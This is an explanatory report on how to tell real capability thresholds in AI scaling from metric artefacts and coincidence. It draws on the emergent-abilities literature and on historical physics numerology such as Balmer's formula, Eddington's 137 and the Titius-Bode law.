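# Telling genuine thresholds in AI capability scaling from numerical coincidence

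## What a threshold claim says and when it would be true

A threshold claim is a claim that something about AI changes sharply at a particular scale, date, ratio or number. Researchers have made such claims about single skills such as arithmetic, about the pace of progress across the industry, and about the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. These claims matter for safety as well as forecasting. If abilities appear without warning, tests on small models reveal little about what a larger one will do, whereas better measurement could give warning of abilities that grow smoothly and only look abrupt.

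A well-known case is GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI described in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports how accurately these models added three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%.

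Perhaps the largest model had acquired something the small ones lacked, such as a working procedure for carrying digits. Or perhaps each increase in size made the models somewhat better at every digit, but the score hid the early gains because it gave no credit for nearly correct sums. The three percentages alone fit both explanations, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that hidden gradual gains explain this case and many like it.

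### Scale, loss and scaling curves

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Scale means the size of the training run, which researchers measure in parameters, tokens of training text, or computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, that comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

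A threshold can seem to fall in a different place depending on which of these counts goes on the horizontal axis. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the scale at which various models first did clearly better than guessing. On many subjects of MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, two DeepMind models did so at the same 5 × 10²³ operations. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla had 70 billion, so their breakpoints differ by a factor of four when scale is measured in parameters instead of operations.

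During pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, developers track the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text it did not train on. They compute it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% on the right token, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%.

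Loss tends to fall with scale along a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues use the form

L(N) = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Suppose α is −0.1. Each tenfold increase in N then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, so a model family that starts at 3.0 goes to 2.38, 1.89 and 1.50 over a thousandfold increase in size. Equal ratios make a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and anyone can lay a ruler along it to forecast the next model. Loss curves of this type have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei and colleagues note.

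Users care more about tasks than about loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Exact string match, for instance, gives a score of 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. A scaling curve can plot either loss or a benchmark score against scale, and the two often look quite different. Scaling laws generally forecast only the loss, according to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), and mostly do not show when a particular skill will arrive. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are predictable although individual days are not. Loss and score can also diverge within a single task. On six tasks where small models scored near chance, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving.

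### Jumps, kinks and critical ratios

Threshold claims come in three kinds, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

A jump is a sudden change in the level of a curve. Gopher is another example, along with the GPT-3 sums. Its versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, and the full model scored 60%. To support a claim that there is a jump, a researcher needs measurements close to the breakpoint on both sides, because a steep but smooth climb looks the same as a step when the gap between model sizes is wide.

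A kink is a sudden change in slope, with no change in level. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a kink in the best ECI score at April 2024, after which the score rose about 90% faster. An index that had gained 8 points a year would then gain about 15. Kinks are slow to show themselves: on those figures the new trend is less than 2 points above the old one after three months, and 7 points above it after a year. The date is uncertain as well. Epoch AI mentions a 40% acceleration on a different measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, and that one falls in October 2024. (A later speed-up, at Anthropic, is the background to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

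Jumps and kinks can occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several curves on four metrics. On three of them, two straight lines described the data best, and reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth metric showed no acceleration. On any single metric, several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the choice of two straight lines rests on the metrics taken together.

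A critical ratio is a ratio of two training quantities at which behaviour supposedly changes or is optimal. The best-known example is the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, drawn from DeepMind's Chinchilla work. There need not be an abrupt change at such a ratio. The loss may have a shallow minimum there, so that 15 or 30 tokens per parameter would do almost as well. The claim is about the value of the ratio and how widely it holds.

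### The 2022 definition of an emergent ability

Much of the dispute over jumps in capability goes back to Wei and colleagues, who defined an emergent ability as one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve for an emergent ability, performance stays near random up to a critical scale and then climbs well above random.

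Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish sharpness, meaning that an ability goes from absent to present almost at once, from unpredictability, meaning that no one can foresee the scale at which this happens. Wei and colleagues describe a case that shows how wrong a forecast can be. GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

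In this literature, sharp changes are often also unpredictable, but one property can occur without the other. Suppose an underlying score is 40 at 10²² operations and rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in computing. If evaluators report only whether a model reaches a pass mark of 60, the result jumps from fail to pass at 10²⁴ operations, and anyone who knows the underlying score can calculate that point in advance. A skill can also come as a surprise because nobody has looked for it. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* reports that users discovered GPT-3 could reason in written steps only months after its wide release. That delay doesn't show whether the skill had grown abruptly with scale.

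The word "emergent" also has broader meanings, which cause confusion. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an older sense in which everything a neural network learns is emergent, because its designers specify only the structure and the training procedure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) points to studies that apply the word to any ability a model wasn't explicitly trained for. An ability can be emergent in either sense and still follow a smooth curve, so neither is a threshold claim.

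### What "genuine" means

In the rest of this report, a threshold is genuine if the change still appears with different metrics, samples and analyses, recurs in new models, and has a cause that predicts where it occurs.

The part about cause is the hardest to satisfy, and it also determines what "recurs" should mean. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 93 °C at an altitude of 2,000 metres. The physics of vapour pressure explains both figures, so the change in threshold supports the explanation. Thresholds in AI also move. Wei and colleagues write that the scale of emergence is "not an immutable property", and list 14 tasks on which PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, although GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Better training data may be the reason. This evidence contradicts a claim that the ability needs 100 billion parameters,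 but a claim about some underlying quantity that PaLM reached with fewer parameters could still be right, provided somebody names the quantity and can measure it.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets a similar standard. A claim has to name the sequence of models, the distribution of tasks and the metric, and it is stronger when it "survives metric, slice, prompt, and mechanism checks" (a slice is a subset of the test, such as the hard questions). For a mechanism, Zhao asks for an internal feature that predicts the ability, an intervention that removes it, another that restores it, and a mathematical model that predicts the threshold. Few published claims come close to meeting this standard. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relies on breaks that appear together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.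 This agreement makes it unlikely that one badly chosen metric produced the break. It is weaker evidence on the other points, because an accident in a training run can affect every measure taken from it.

A threshold can matter a great deal in practice even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. In the pass-mark example, lowering the mark from 60 to 50 moves the breakpoint from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ without changing any model. The mark may still be the right thing to watch, because someone who needs correct sums can't rely on a model that is right 8% of the time.

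Company safety policies contain thresholds that have consequences because people agreed they should. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Crossing such a threshold is not evidence that the models changed abruptly.

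### Null models, p-values and confidence intervals

Every check on a threshold claim compares the data with a null model, which is a stated description of the data we would expect if there were no threshold, or if a match were due to chance. If a model answers 35 out of 100 four-choice questions correctly, the null model might be that it guesses, with a 25% chance of being right on each question. Guessing would produce 35 or more correct answers less than 2% of the time. This probability is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null model is true. It is not the probability that the null model is true. The p-value is valid only if the researcher chose this test in advance, rather than picking it out of fifty because its result looked striking.

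It is easier to choose the wrong null model than to miscalculate the p-value. GPT-3's 80% on three-digit sums shows that the largest model wasn't guessing, but no one had seriously proposed that it was. The score is still consistent with accuracy on each digit improving smoothly with scale. To support a claim of a jump, a researcher has to show that smooth improvement, scored with the same metric, fits the results badly.

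A confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably consistent with the data. For 35 correct out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 45%; a method that builds intervals this way captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. With 1,000 questions and the same score, the interval would shrink to roughly 32% to 38%. Adding tasks also narrowed the interval for METR's time horizon, an estimate of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a given reliability. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. With an interval that wide, it is still hard to tell from only a few models when a kink in the trend occurred.

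### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first, such as rescoring saved outputs, which takes an afternoon. Training a new family of models can cost millions of dollars, and many claims fail before that becomes necessary.

1. Metric. Score the same outputs with a rule that gives partial credit, and see whether the jump remains.
2. Sampling. Ask whether the test has enough questions to tell a weak model from a helpless one, whether the model sizes lie close enough together, and whether runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, agree.
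3. Break test. Fit a curve with a breakpoint and a smooth curve to the same data, and compare them fairly.
4. Search correction. Count the tasks, dates and metrics that the researchers could have reported, and adjust for the look-elsewhere effect, which is the rise in the chance of a striking result somewhere when many places are searched.
5. Constants. If the claim rests on a special number or ratio, work out how often a match that close would arise by chance, and how far the number shifts with the data and the method of fitting.
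6. Mechanism. Look for a cause, and use it to calculate where the threshold ought to fall.
7. Replication. Write the prediction down, then test it on models that played no part in forming it.

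## Numerical coincidences in physics and how to score them

People have been finding suspiciously neat numbers in nature for two hundred years, and better measurements have since settled most of the cases. This record is useful because threshold claims often start the same way, with somebody noticing a pattern in a few numbers, and an explanation comes later, if at all. In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, the statistician I. J. Good calls a formula numerology if it equates two numbers and nobody has explained why they should agree. He intends no occult meaning or insult. In his view, quantum mechanics and quantitative chemistry both began as numerology, though he adds that a lot of numerology is bad.

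### Formulas that theory explained

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at separate wavelengths, called lines. Balmer's 1885 paper, translated in *Johann Jacob Balmer (1825-1898)*, starts from four lines that Anders Ångström had measured very precisely. Balmer noticed that multiplying one number, 3645.6 (in ten-millionths of a millimetre), by the simple fractions 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 gave the four wavelengths. Rewritten as 9/5, 16/12, 25/21 and 36/32, the fractions follow the rule m²/(m² − 4) for m = 3, 4, 5 and 6. The largest error was about 1 part in 40,000.

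Setting m = 7 gave a fifth line at 3969.65, which Balmer had never heard of. A colleague told him that two astronomers, Hermann Vogel and William Huggins, had already measured it and several more. Vogel's value for the fifth line was 3969. Huggins had measured the next four at 3887.5, 3834, 3795 and 3767.5, and the formula gives 3888.6, 3835.0, 3797.5 and 3770.2. Balmer's second note, *Zweite Notiz über die Spectrallinien des Wasserstoffs*, reports that still more of Huggins's lines fit, with a small discrepancy that grows with m.

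In 1913 Niels Bohr derived the rule from a model of the atom. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), in *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model* (2026), gives his formula for a wavelength λ as

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

where n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers. With n₁ = 2 this is Balmer's rule, and his 3645.6 turns out to be 4/R. Bohr didn't have to fit R to the lines, because his model gives it in terms of the electron's mass and charge, the speed of light and Planck's constant. An old textbook chapter, *Preliminary Survey*, compares the two values in units of frequency: 3.286 × 10¹⁵ per second from the theory, and 3.2906 × 10¹⁵ from the spectrum.

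The derivation also corrected Balmer. His formula was excellent for the series he had data on, and he had guessed that other series of lines might follow m²/(m² − n²) with the same 3645.6 in front. In Bohr's formula the number in front is n²/R, which grows with n. For the next series, n = 3, Balmer's version puts the longest wavelength at 8,333 ångströms, while Bohr's correctly puts it at about 18,750.

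Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016), in *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, give another example of a match that has an explanation. A perfectly black object at temperature T radiates power in proportion to T⁴. The constant of proportionality is 40.8026... times k⁴/(h³c²), where k is Boltzmann's constant, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. The units determine the combination of k, h and c, but not the number in front. That number equals 2π⁵/15 to seven figures. Planck's theory of radiation explains the match, because it gives the number as 2π times the integral of x³/(eˣ − 1) from zero to infinity, and that integral is exactly π⁴/15. Without the theory, 2π⁵/15 looks no more meaningful than many expressions that turned out to be coincidences.

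### Prout and Eddington

In 1815 William Prout suggested that all atomic weights are multiples of the weight of hydrogen, and inferred that all elements consist of hydrogen. The evidence at the time was weak. Good checked the idea against a table of 49 atomic weights from 1960. Weights scattered at random would fall within 0.1 of a whole number one time in five, so he expected 9.8 such weights and counted 27. The probability of 27 or more by chance is less than one in ten million.

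Prout's hypothesis is nevertheless false. Many elements are mixtures of isotopes (atoms with different numbers of neutrons), protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass, and a nucleus weighs a little less than its parts. But nuclei do consist of particles of nearly equal mass, which is why many atomic weights are close to integers. Good thinks statisticians are too quick to say "rejected" in such cases. He would prefer to say that the data show the hypothesis is inexact.

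The fine-structure constant measures the strength of the electromagnetic force and has the same value in any system of units. Arthur Eddington, a leading astronomer, argued that its inverse had to be exactly 136, the number of independent entries in a symmetric 16 × 16 table of numbers. Measurements were closer to 137. Kilmister (2009) notes in *Electric charge* that by 1936 Eddington knew that 1/136 was not the measured value. Eddington then amended the argument to give exactly 137, and the magazine *Punch* called him "Sir Arthur Adding-One", as David Darling's *Eddington, Arthur Stanley (1882–1944)* recounts.

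According to *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics*, the extra unit came from an energy term for the interchange of two particles. Few physicists accepted the reasoning. *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory* describes a conference at which physicists told Eddington, very politely, that his methods contradicted ordinary quantum mechanics and relativity. Measurements ruled out 137 as well. The value Good used in 1989, 137.0359914, differs from 137 by more than 30,000 times its uncertainty.

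### The Titius-Bode law

The Titius-Bode law gives the distances of the planets from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, as 0.4 + 0.15 × 2ⁱ. Venus has i = 1, the Earth has i = 2, and so on outwards.

| Body | Formula | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Asteroid belt (Ceres) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
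| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The Titius-Bode law predicted the distances of Uranus and Ceres, the largest asteroid, before they were discovered in 1781 and 1801, but its prediction for Neptune was off by almost 30%. Its fit to Mercury is also less impressive than it looks. The natural value of i for Mercury is 0, which gives 0.55, so the law's users set i to minus infinity to get 0.4.

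Statisticians have disagreed about how surprising the fit is, mainly because they chose different null models. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) summarises the argument. In 1969 Good compared the law with planets scattered at random on a logarithmic scale. He left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, applied a penalty factor of 5 for doing so, and found the data 300 to 700 times more probable under the law than under random placement. In 1971 Bradley Efron repeated the analysis with a null model in which the gaps between planets must grow with distance from the Sun, and the ratio fell to 8 to 5. Efron described the exercise as fitting "a three-parameter curve of uncertain form to ten points with three exceptions".

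Hayes and Tremaine objected that Efron's null model had no physical basis either. They built one from the requirement that planets orbit far enough apart that their gravity doesn't disrupt the system. Each planet has an exclusion zone that extends a fraction V of its distance from the Sun on either side. If planets are packed so tightly that their zones touch, each is (1 + V)/(1 − V) times as far from the Sun as the one before, or 1.67 times as far when V = 0.25. Something like the Titius-Bode law therefore follows from stability alone.

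To test this, Hayes and Tremaine generated 4,096 random nine-planet systems for each of nine versions of the exclusion rule, and fitted a curve of the form a + bcⁱ to every one. With no gap allowed for the asteroid belt, between 15% and 70% of the random systems fitted better than the real one, depending on the rule and on how many planets they ignored. They then allowed the random systems the same exceptions that astronomers had allowed ours (one gap and up to three ignored planets), which required 260 trial fits per system. The real Solar System then stood out, with a fitting error 10 to 30 times smaller than the random average when they used all the exceptions. They attributed this to the exceptions, which earlier generations had chosen to suit this particular set of planets.

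A more recent study, *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023), disagrees. It examined 32 systems with at least five planets each, found that they fitted much better than 4,000 random systems, and concluded that a universal physical law exists. But the random systems were not screened for stability, so the comparison can't separate a special law from ordinary regular spacing. The random systems also reached an average R² of about 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit, because any list of distances sorted from smallest to largest lies fairly close to a rising curve. The statistician's column *Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition* mentions a similar experiment, in which some short sequences of unrelated numbers fitted a law of this type extremely well.

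### Good's eight questions

Good proposed eight questions to ask of any such formula:

- (a) Did it agree with the measurements when its author published it?
- (b) Does it agree with the latest ones?
- (c) Has its accuracy improved or got worse since then?
- (d) To how many digits is it correct?
- (e) How complex is it?
- (f) How probable was it before anyone looked at the data?
- (g) Is it likely to survive future measurements?
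- (h) Does it belong to a family of similar formulas that also work?

Balmer's formula does well on (h), since one rule covers many lines. Eddington's 136 had trouble as early as (a).

There is a tradeoff between questions (d) and (e), because a complicated formula can match several digits of almost any number. Good's score is the number of correct digits minus the formula's complexity, also measured in decimal digits. An error of 1 part in 1,000 counts as 3.0 correct digits, and 1 part in 50,000 as 4.7. The complexity is an estimate of how many digits the formula could have matched through its flexibility alone.

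His main example is the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, which was 1836.1527 in the data he used. In 1951 Friedrich Lenz published a paper of a few lines pointing out that this ratio is close to 6π⁵, or 1836.118. The error is 1 part in 53,000, which amounts to 4.7 correct digits.

For the complexity, Good ranked numbers and operations by how readily they turn up in physics, partly by counting them in two articles. The item at rank r gets a probability of 2/((r + 1)(r + 2)). In Lenz's formula, 6 has rank 6 and a probability of 1/28, taking a power has rank 7 and 1/36, π has rank 9 and 1/55, and 5 has rank 13 and 1/105. Multiplied together, these come to about 1 in 5.8 million. Good then makes three adjustments:

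- He multiplies by 2, because 6 × π⁵ and π⁵ × 6 are the same formula.
- He multiplies by 3,672 (twice 1,836), because anyone looking for a match already knows the rough size of the answer and ignores formulas that come nowhere near it.
- He divides by 2 for each of the three numbers, because each could have appeared as its reciprocal.

The result is about 1.6 in 10,000, which is a complexity of 3.8 digits. The score is 4.7 − 3.8 = 0.9.

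Eddington's formula for the proton-to-electron mass ratio divides the larger root of 10x² − 136x + (137/136)^(5/6) = 0 by the smaller. It gives 1836.34, which is correct to 4.0 digits. In measuring the formula's complexity, Good counts a factor of 200 for the idea that the answer should be a ratio of roots, and also counts 136, 5, 6 and the power. He does not count 10 or 137, but the complexity is still 7.5, so the score is −3.5.

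| Formula | Value | Correct digits | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenz: 6π⁵ | 1836.118 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Sirag: 136 × 135/10 | 1836 | 4.1 | 4.4 | −0.3 |
| Worrall: 10⁴/(2e) | 1839.39 | 2.8 | 4.1 | −1.3 |
| Eddington: ratio of roots | 1836.34 | 4.0 | 7.5 | −3.5 |
| Good: 137²/(10 × 46/45) | 1836.10 | 4.5 | 8.9 | −4.4 |
| Parker-Rhodes: long expression in 137π | 1836.1515 | 6.2 | 11.0 | −4.8 |

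Frederick Parker-Rhodes had the most accurate formula and the worst score. Good's own early attempt comes second from bottom.

Lenz's formula is the only one in the table with a positive score, but it is wrong. In 1951 it agreed with measurements to within experimental error, and Good judges that it was then more likely than not to be correct. Taken literally, a score of 0.9 means odds of about 8 to 1 in favor, though Good warns against reading the score so exactly. Even at those odds, a formula will sometimes be wrong. The score also does not account for the other constants that people had tried to express in this way.

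Most importantly, the score ignores how large the error is relative to the measurement uncertainty. By 1989 physicists had measured the ratio so precisely that 6π⁵ was about 900 standard errors away. Good penalizes this separately, by 0.217 × (s² − 1) digits for a formula that is s standard errors off. At s = 900 the penalty is about 176,000 digits, which no amount of simplicity can outweigh. He deliberately leaves this penalty out of the score so that the score can be used to judge whether an inexact formula might, like Prout's, still point to something true.

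### Counting all the simple expressions

Amir and colleagues took a more mechanical approach to Lenz's formula. They asked how often a random number would match some simple expression, using a null model with four steps.

1. Choose the ingredients. They allow 14 constants: the whole numbers from 1 to 9, π, e, the Euler-Mascheroni constant (0.577...), the golden ratio (1.618...) and its reciprocal. There are seven operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, roots and logarithms.
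2. Build every expression that combines two constants with one operation and then combines the result with a third constant. To get 6π⁵, raise π to the power 5 and multiply by 6. There are 14³ × 7² = 134,456 such expressions, or about 10^5.1.
3. Define the targets. A five-digit number has four digits before the decimal point and one after, such as 1836.1, and a three-digit number looks like 45.7.
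4. Count the share of targets that at least one expression matches in every digit.

The expressions cover all the one-digit and two-digit numbers, about 86% of the three-digit numbers, and 1.2% of the five-digit numbers. Coverage falls steeply because most of the expressions have small values, and only about 2,000 lie between 1,000 and 10,000. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers in that range, so the expressions could cover at most 2.2% of them, and they cover fewer because many coincide.

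Amir and colleagues conclude that Lenz's match should surprise us "at least mildly", but that a neat expression for a constant known to three or four digits means nothing. The 1.2% probability applies to one constant chosen in advance. Someone who tries 60 constants has about an even chance of finding at least one match that good, which is an instance of the look-elsewhere effect.

The result also depends on which constants are allowed. When the researchers added a longer list of constants named after mathematicians, the coverage of five-digit numbers rose from 1.2% to 42%. The choice of units can produce coincidences too. Forty-two days contain exactly 10! seconds (10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1), but only because of how long people chose to make a second. The proton-to-electron mass ratio avoids this problem because it has no units.

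### The objection that complexity is subjective

The choice of constants can move the answer from 1.2% to 42%, and Good's ranks are largely his own opinion, so one might doubt that either method measures anything. Good opens his chapter by warning about its subjective content. He compares his two sample articles, which gave quite different counts, to a pair of bad clocks.

People also disagree about question (f), the probability before seeing the data. Good put the chance that Eddington's 136 was fundamental at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 4, partly out of respect for Eddington's intuition. Stephen Wolfram writes in *Numerology* that he would be very surprised if simple traditional formulas gave the constants that happen to be easy for us to measure.

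The practical reply is to change the judgements and see which verdicts hold. If we drop the factor of 200 that Good counted against Eddington for the ratio of roots, the score rises by 2.3 digits but is still negative, at −1.2. If π and 5 are half as familiar as Good thought, at ranks 18 and 26 instead of 9 and 13, the complexity of 6π⁵ rises by 1.1 digits and its score drops from 0.9 to about −0.2. Good's verdict against Eddington is therefore fairly safe, but his verdict in favour of Lenz depends on the ranks he gave π and 5.

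Another way to score a coincidence is to apply one fixed rule to the measured value and its neighbours. *Numerical search for a fundamental theory* defines the complexity of a small interval as the least number of elementary functions needed to produce a number inside it, starting from π, e and 1. A computer program calculates this complexity for 300 neighbouring intervals around a measured constant. If the interval containing the measured value needs as many functions as the rest, there is no coincidence to explain. This was the result in one of the tests with the weak coupling constant, which sets the strength of the force behind some kinds of radioactive decay.

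Someone still has to choose the functions, but an odd choice affects the neighbouring numbers as much as the target. The same precaution works for any claim about a special number. Researchers have to fix the list of ingredients before the search, because they can always find a list afterwards that makes the favoured expression look simple.

### How a pattern gets rescued

Good had a numerological hypothesis of his own, and his candid account of it shows how such ideas persist despite contrary evidence. It concerns hadrons, which are particles made of quarks, such as the proton and neutron. Good took pairs of hadrons that differ only in that one has an up quark where the other has a down quark, and calculated the mass difference as a fraction of the lighter mass. For the proton and neutron, this is 0.001378416. He noticed that 136/720 of the fine-structure constant is 0.001378389.

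That was more than 4 standard errors too low on the mass data he used. But when he replaced the constant with a slightly larger quantity, which he called the relativistic fine-structure constant, he got 0.001378413, less than half a standard error from the measured value. Good argued that the replacement was natural, and cut his prior probability by a factor of 3 to allow for it.

He then divided the mass differences of other pairs by the same number, 0.001378413, and got results such as 47.95, 1.94, 2.974 and 5.914. He hypothesised that the true values are whole numbers and tested this with Bayes factors. Each factor is the probability of the data if the true value is a whole number, divided by their probability if it could be anything. For seven pairs, the product of the factors was 17.5 million in favour of whole numbers.

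An eighth pair, B⁺ and B⁰, which contain the heavy bottom quark, gave 0.26 with a standard error of 0.15. Good called this "somewhat of a setback" and considered three explanations: the two masses might be equal, making the true value zero; the standard error, which came from a single experiment, might be too small; or the hypothesis might apply only to particles without heavy quarks. He chose the last and dropped the pair.

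Good's own formula shows how much leaving out this pair helped his result. If zero is an acceptable whole number, the pair has a Bayes factor of 0.59, and leaving it out makes little difference. But Good thought it physically unlikely that the two masses were equal. Without zero, the nearest candidate is 1, which is almost 5 standard errors away, and the factor is about 0.000014. Including the pair with that factor cuts the total from 17.5 million to about 240. Nearly all the remaining support comes from the proton and neutron, which contribute a factor of 83,000 by themselves. The other seven pairs together would count against the hypothesis by more than 300 to 1.

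The exclusion had some basis. Bottom quarks are far heavier than the others in his list, and Good had already limited the hypothesis to swaps of the two lightest quarks. But he made the exclusion after seeing which pair failed, so the remaining pairs could no longer count as an independent test. He also noticed that all seven results fell short of the proposed whole numbers, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 200. In response, he sketched a modified hypothesis in which heavier quarks cause larger shortfalls.

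The neutron-to-proton mass ratio is now known to ten decimal places, about 1.0013784195. Good's formula gives 1.0013784133, which is more than ten standard errors below the measured value.

Leaving Mercury, Neptune and Pluto out of the Titius-Bode law because they don't fit is like leaving one family of models off a scaling curve because it shows no jump. The remedy is to report the result with and without the excluded cases, and to treat the narrower claim as a prediction about cases nobody has looked at yet.

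### More digits, new cases and derivations in advance

Scores are most useful when there is no more data to be had. When there is, the history of these formulas suggests stronger tests.

One test is to wait for better measurements, because only a true formula keeps matching as more digits become known. Lenz's formula had 4.7 correct digits in 1989. It still has 4.7 when compared with the 2015 value that Amir and colleagues quote, 1836.15267245, but the error is now about 46,000 times the uncertainty. Physics Today's *A mathematician's version of the fine-structure constant* (1971) reported a formula by Armand Wyler, built from integers and π, that agreed with experiment to within half a part per million. The measurement was only good to 1.5 parts per million, so the formula matched it within the uncertainty. Wyler's formula gives 137.03608 for the inverse of the constant, which differs from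 the modern value of 137.035999 by several thousand times the present uncertainty.

People still write formulas for the inverse fine-structure constant. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) reproduces a description of two expressions, attributed to Chen and colleagues, that give 137.035999037 and 137.035999112 and supposedly bracket the true value. The internationally recommended value from 2018, 137.035999084, lies between them, but the 2022 value, 137.035999177, is above both.

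Testing a formula on new cases is often quicker than measuring the old ones to more digits. Balmer's formula passed such a test within weeks of his writing it down, when it matched spectral lines he hadn't known about. The Kepler space telescope provided new cases for the Titius-Bode law by finding stars with several planets. In 2013 Timothy Bovaird and Charles Lineweaver used a generalised version of the law to predict 141 undiscovered planets in 68 systems. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched the telescope's data for 97 of them and found five candidates near the predicted places. They had expected to find more if the law was right, and called its predictive power questionable.

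However, a missing planet is weaker evidence than a missing spectral line. Kepler detects a planet only when it passes in front of its star, so it misses planets whose orbits are tilted. It also misses planets that are too small. Bovaird and Lineweaver's reply, *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions* (2014), counts the five as confirmations. It estimates the tilt of each system and ranks the predictions by how likely the planet is to cross its star. This makes the next search a fairer test, because a tilted orbit is a less likely explanation if a planet near the top of the list isn't found.

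The most convincing evidence is a derivation that could have come out wrong. Good suspected that Parker-Rhodes found a fraction close to the measured value and then built his explanation around it. He wrote that the explanation would have been far more convincing if Parker-Rhodes had produced it without knowing the measured value, and he thought the same of Eddington's explanation.

Bohr's treatment of helium shows the difference. Astronomers had seen a set of lines in the spectrum of the star Zeta Puppis and thought they came from an unusual form of hydrogen. Bohr's model implied that they came from helium atoms that had lost one electron, and that the constant R should be exactly 4 times as large for these atoms as for hydrogen. Alfred Fowler, who had produced the lines in his laboratory, objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016.

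Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, when the nucleus and the electron both move around their common centre of mass. The electron has about 1/1836 of the mass of a hydrogen nucleus and 1/7294 of the mass of a helium nucleus. Allowing for this motion changes the ratio to 4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294), or 4.00163. According to AIP, Fowler accepted the result.

Bohr made this correction after hearing of the discrepancy, just as Eddington changed 136 to 137 and Good dropped his eighth pair. But ordinary mechanics had required the correction from the start, and it contained nothing he could adjust. If the measured ratio had been 4.003, the same correction would have given the wrong answer.

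## Checking whether the metric creates the jump

A metric can produce a jump even when the models it scores are improving steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues showed how in 2023, using simple arithmetic. Researchers can usually check a reported jump for this effect using the models' saved outputs or the probabilities they gave to each answer, without any new training.

### Exact match on long answers

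The argument starts from the power law for loss. If a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α on each token, the probability p that it picks the right token is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Exact match gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

exact match ≈ p^L

A less strict metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly L(1 − p), so the score improves in proportion to any gain in p.

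The table shows this calculation for a ten-token answer. The last column gives the required model size relative to the first row if α is −0.5.

| p | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact match | Relative model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 3 | 2.8% | 3.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 | 35% | 43 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 60% | 180 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% | 4,800 |

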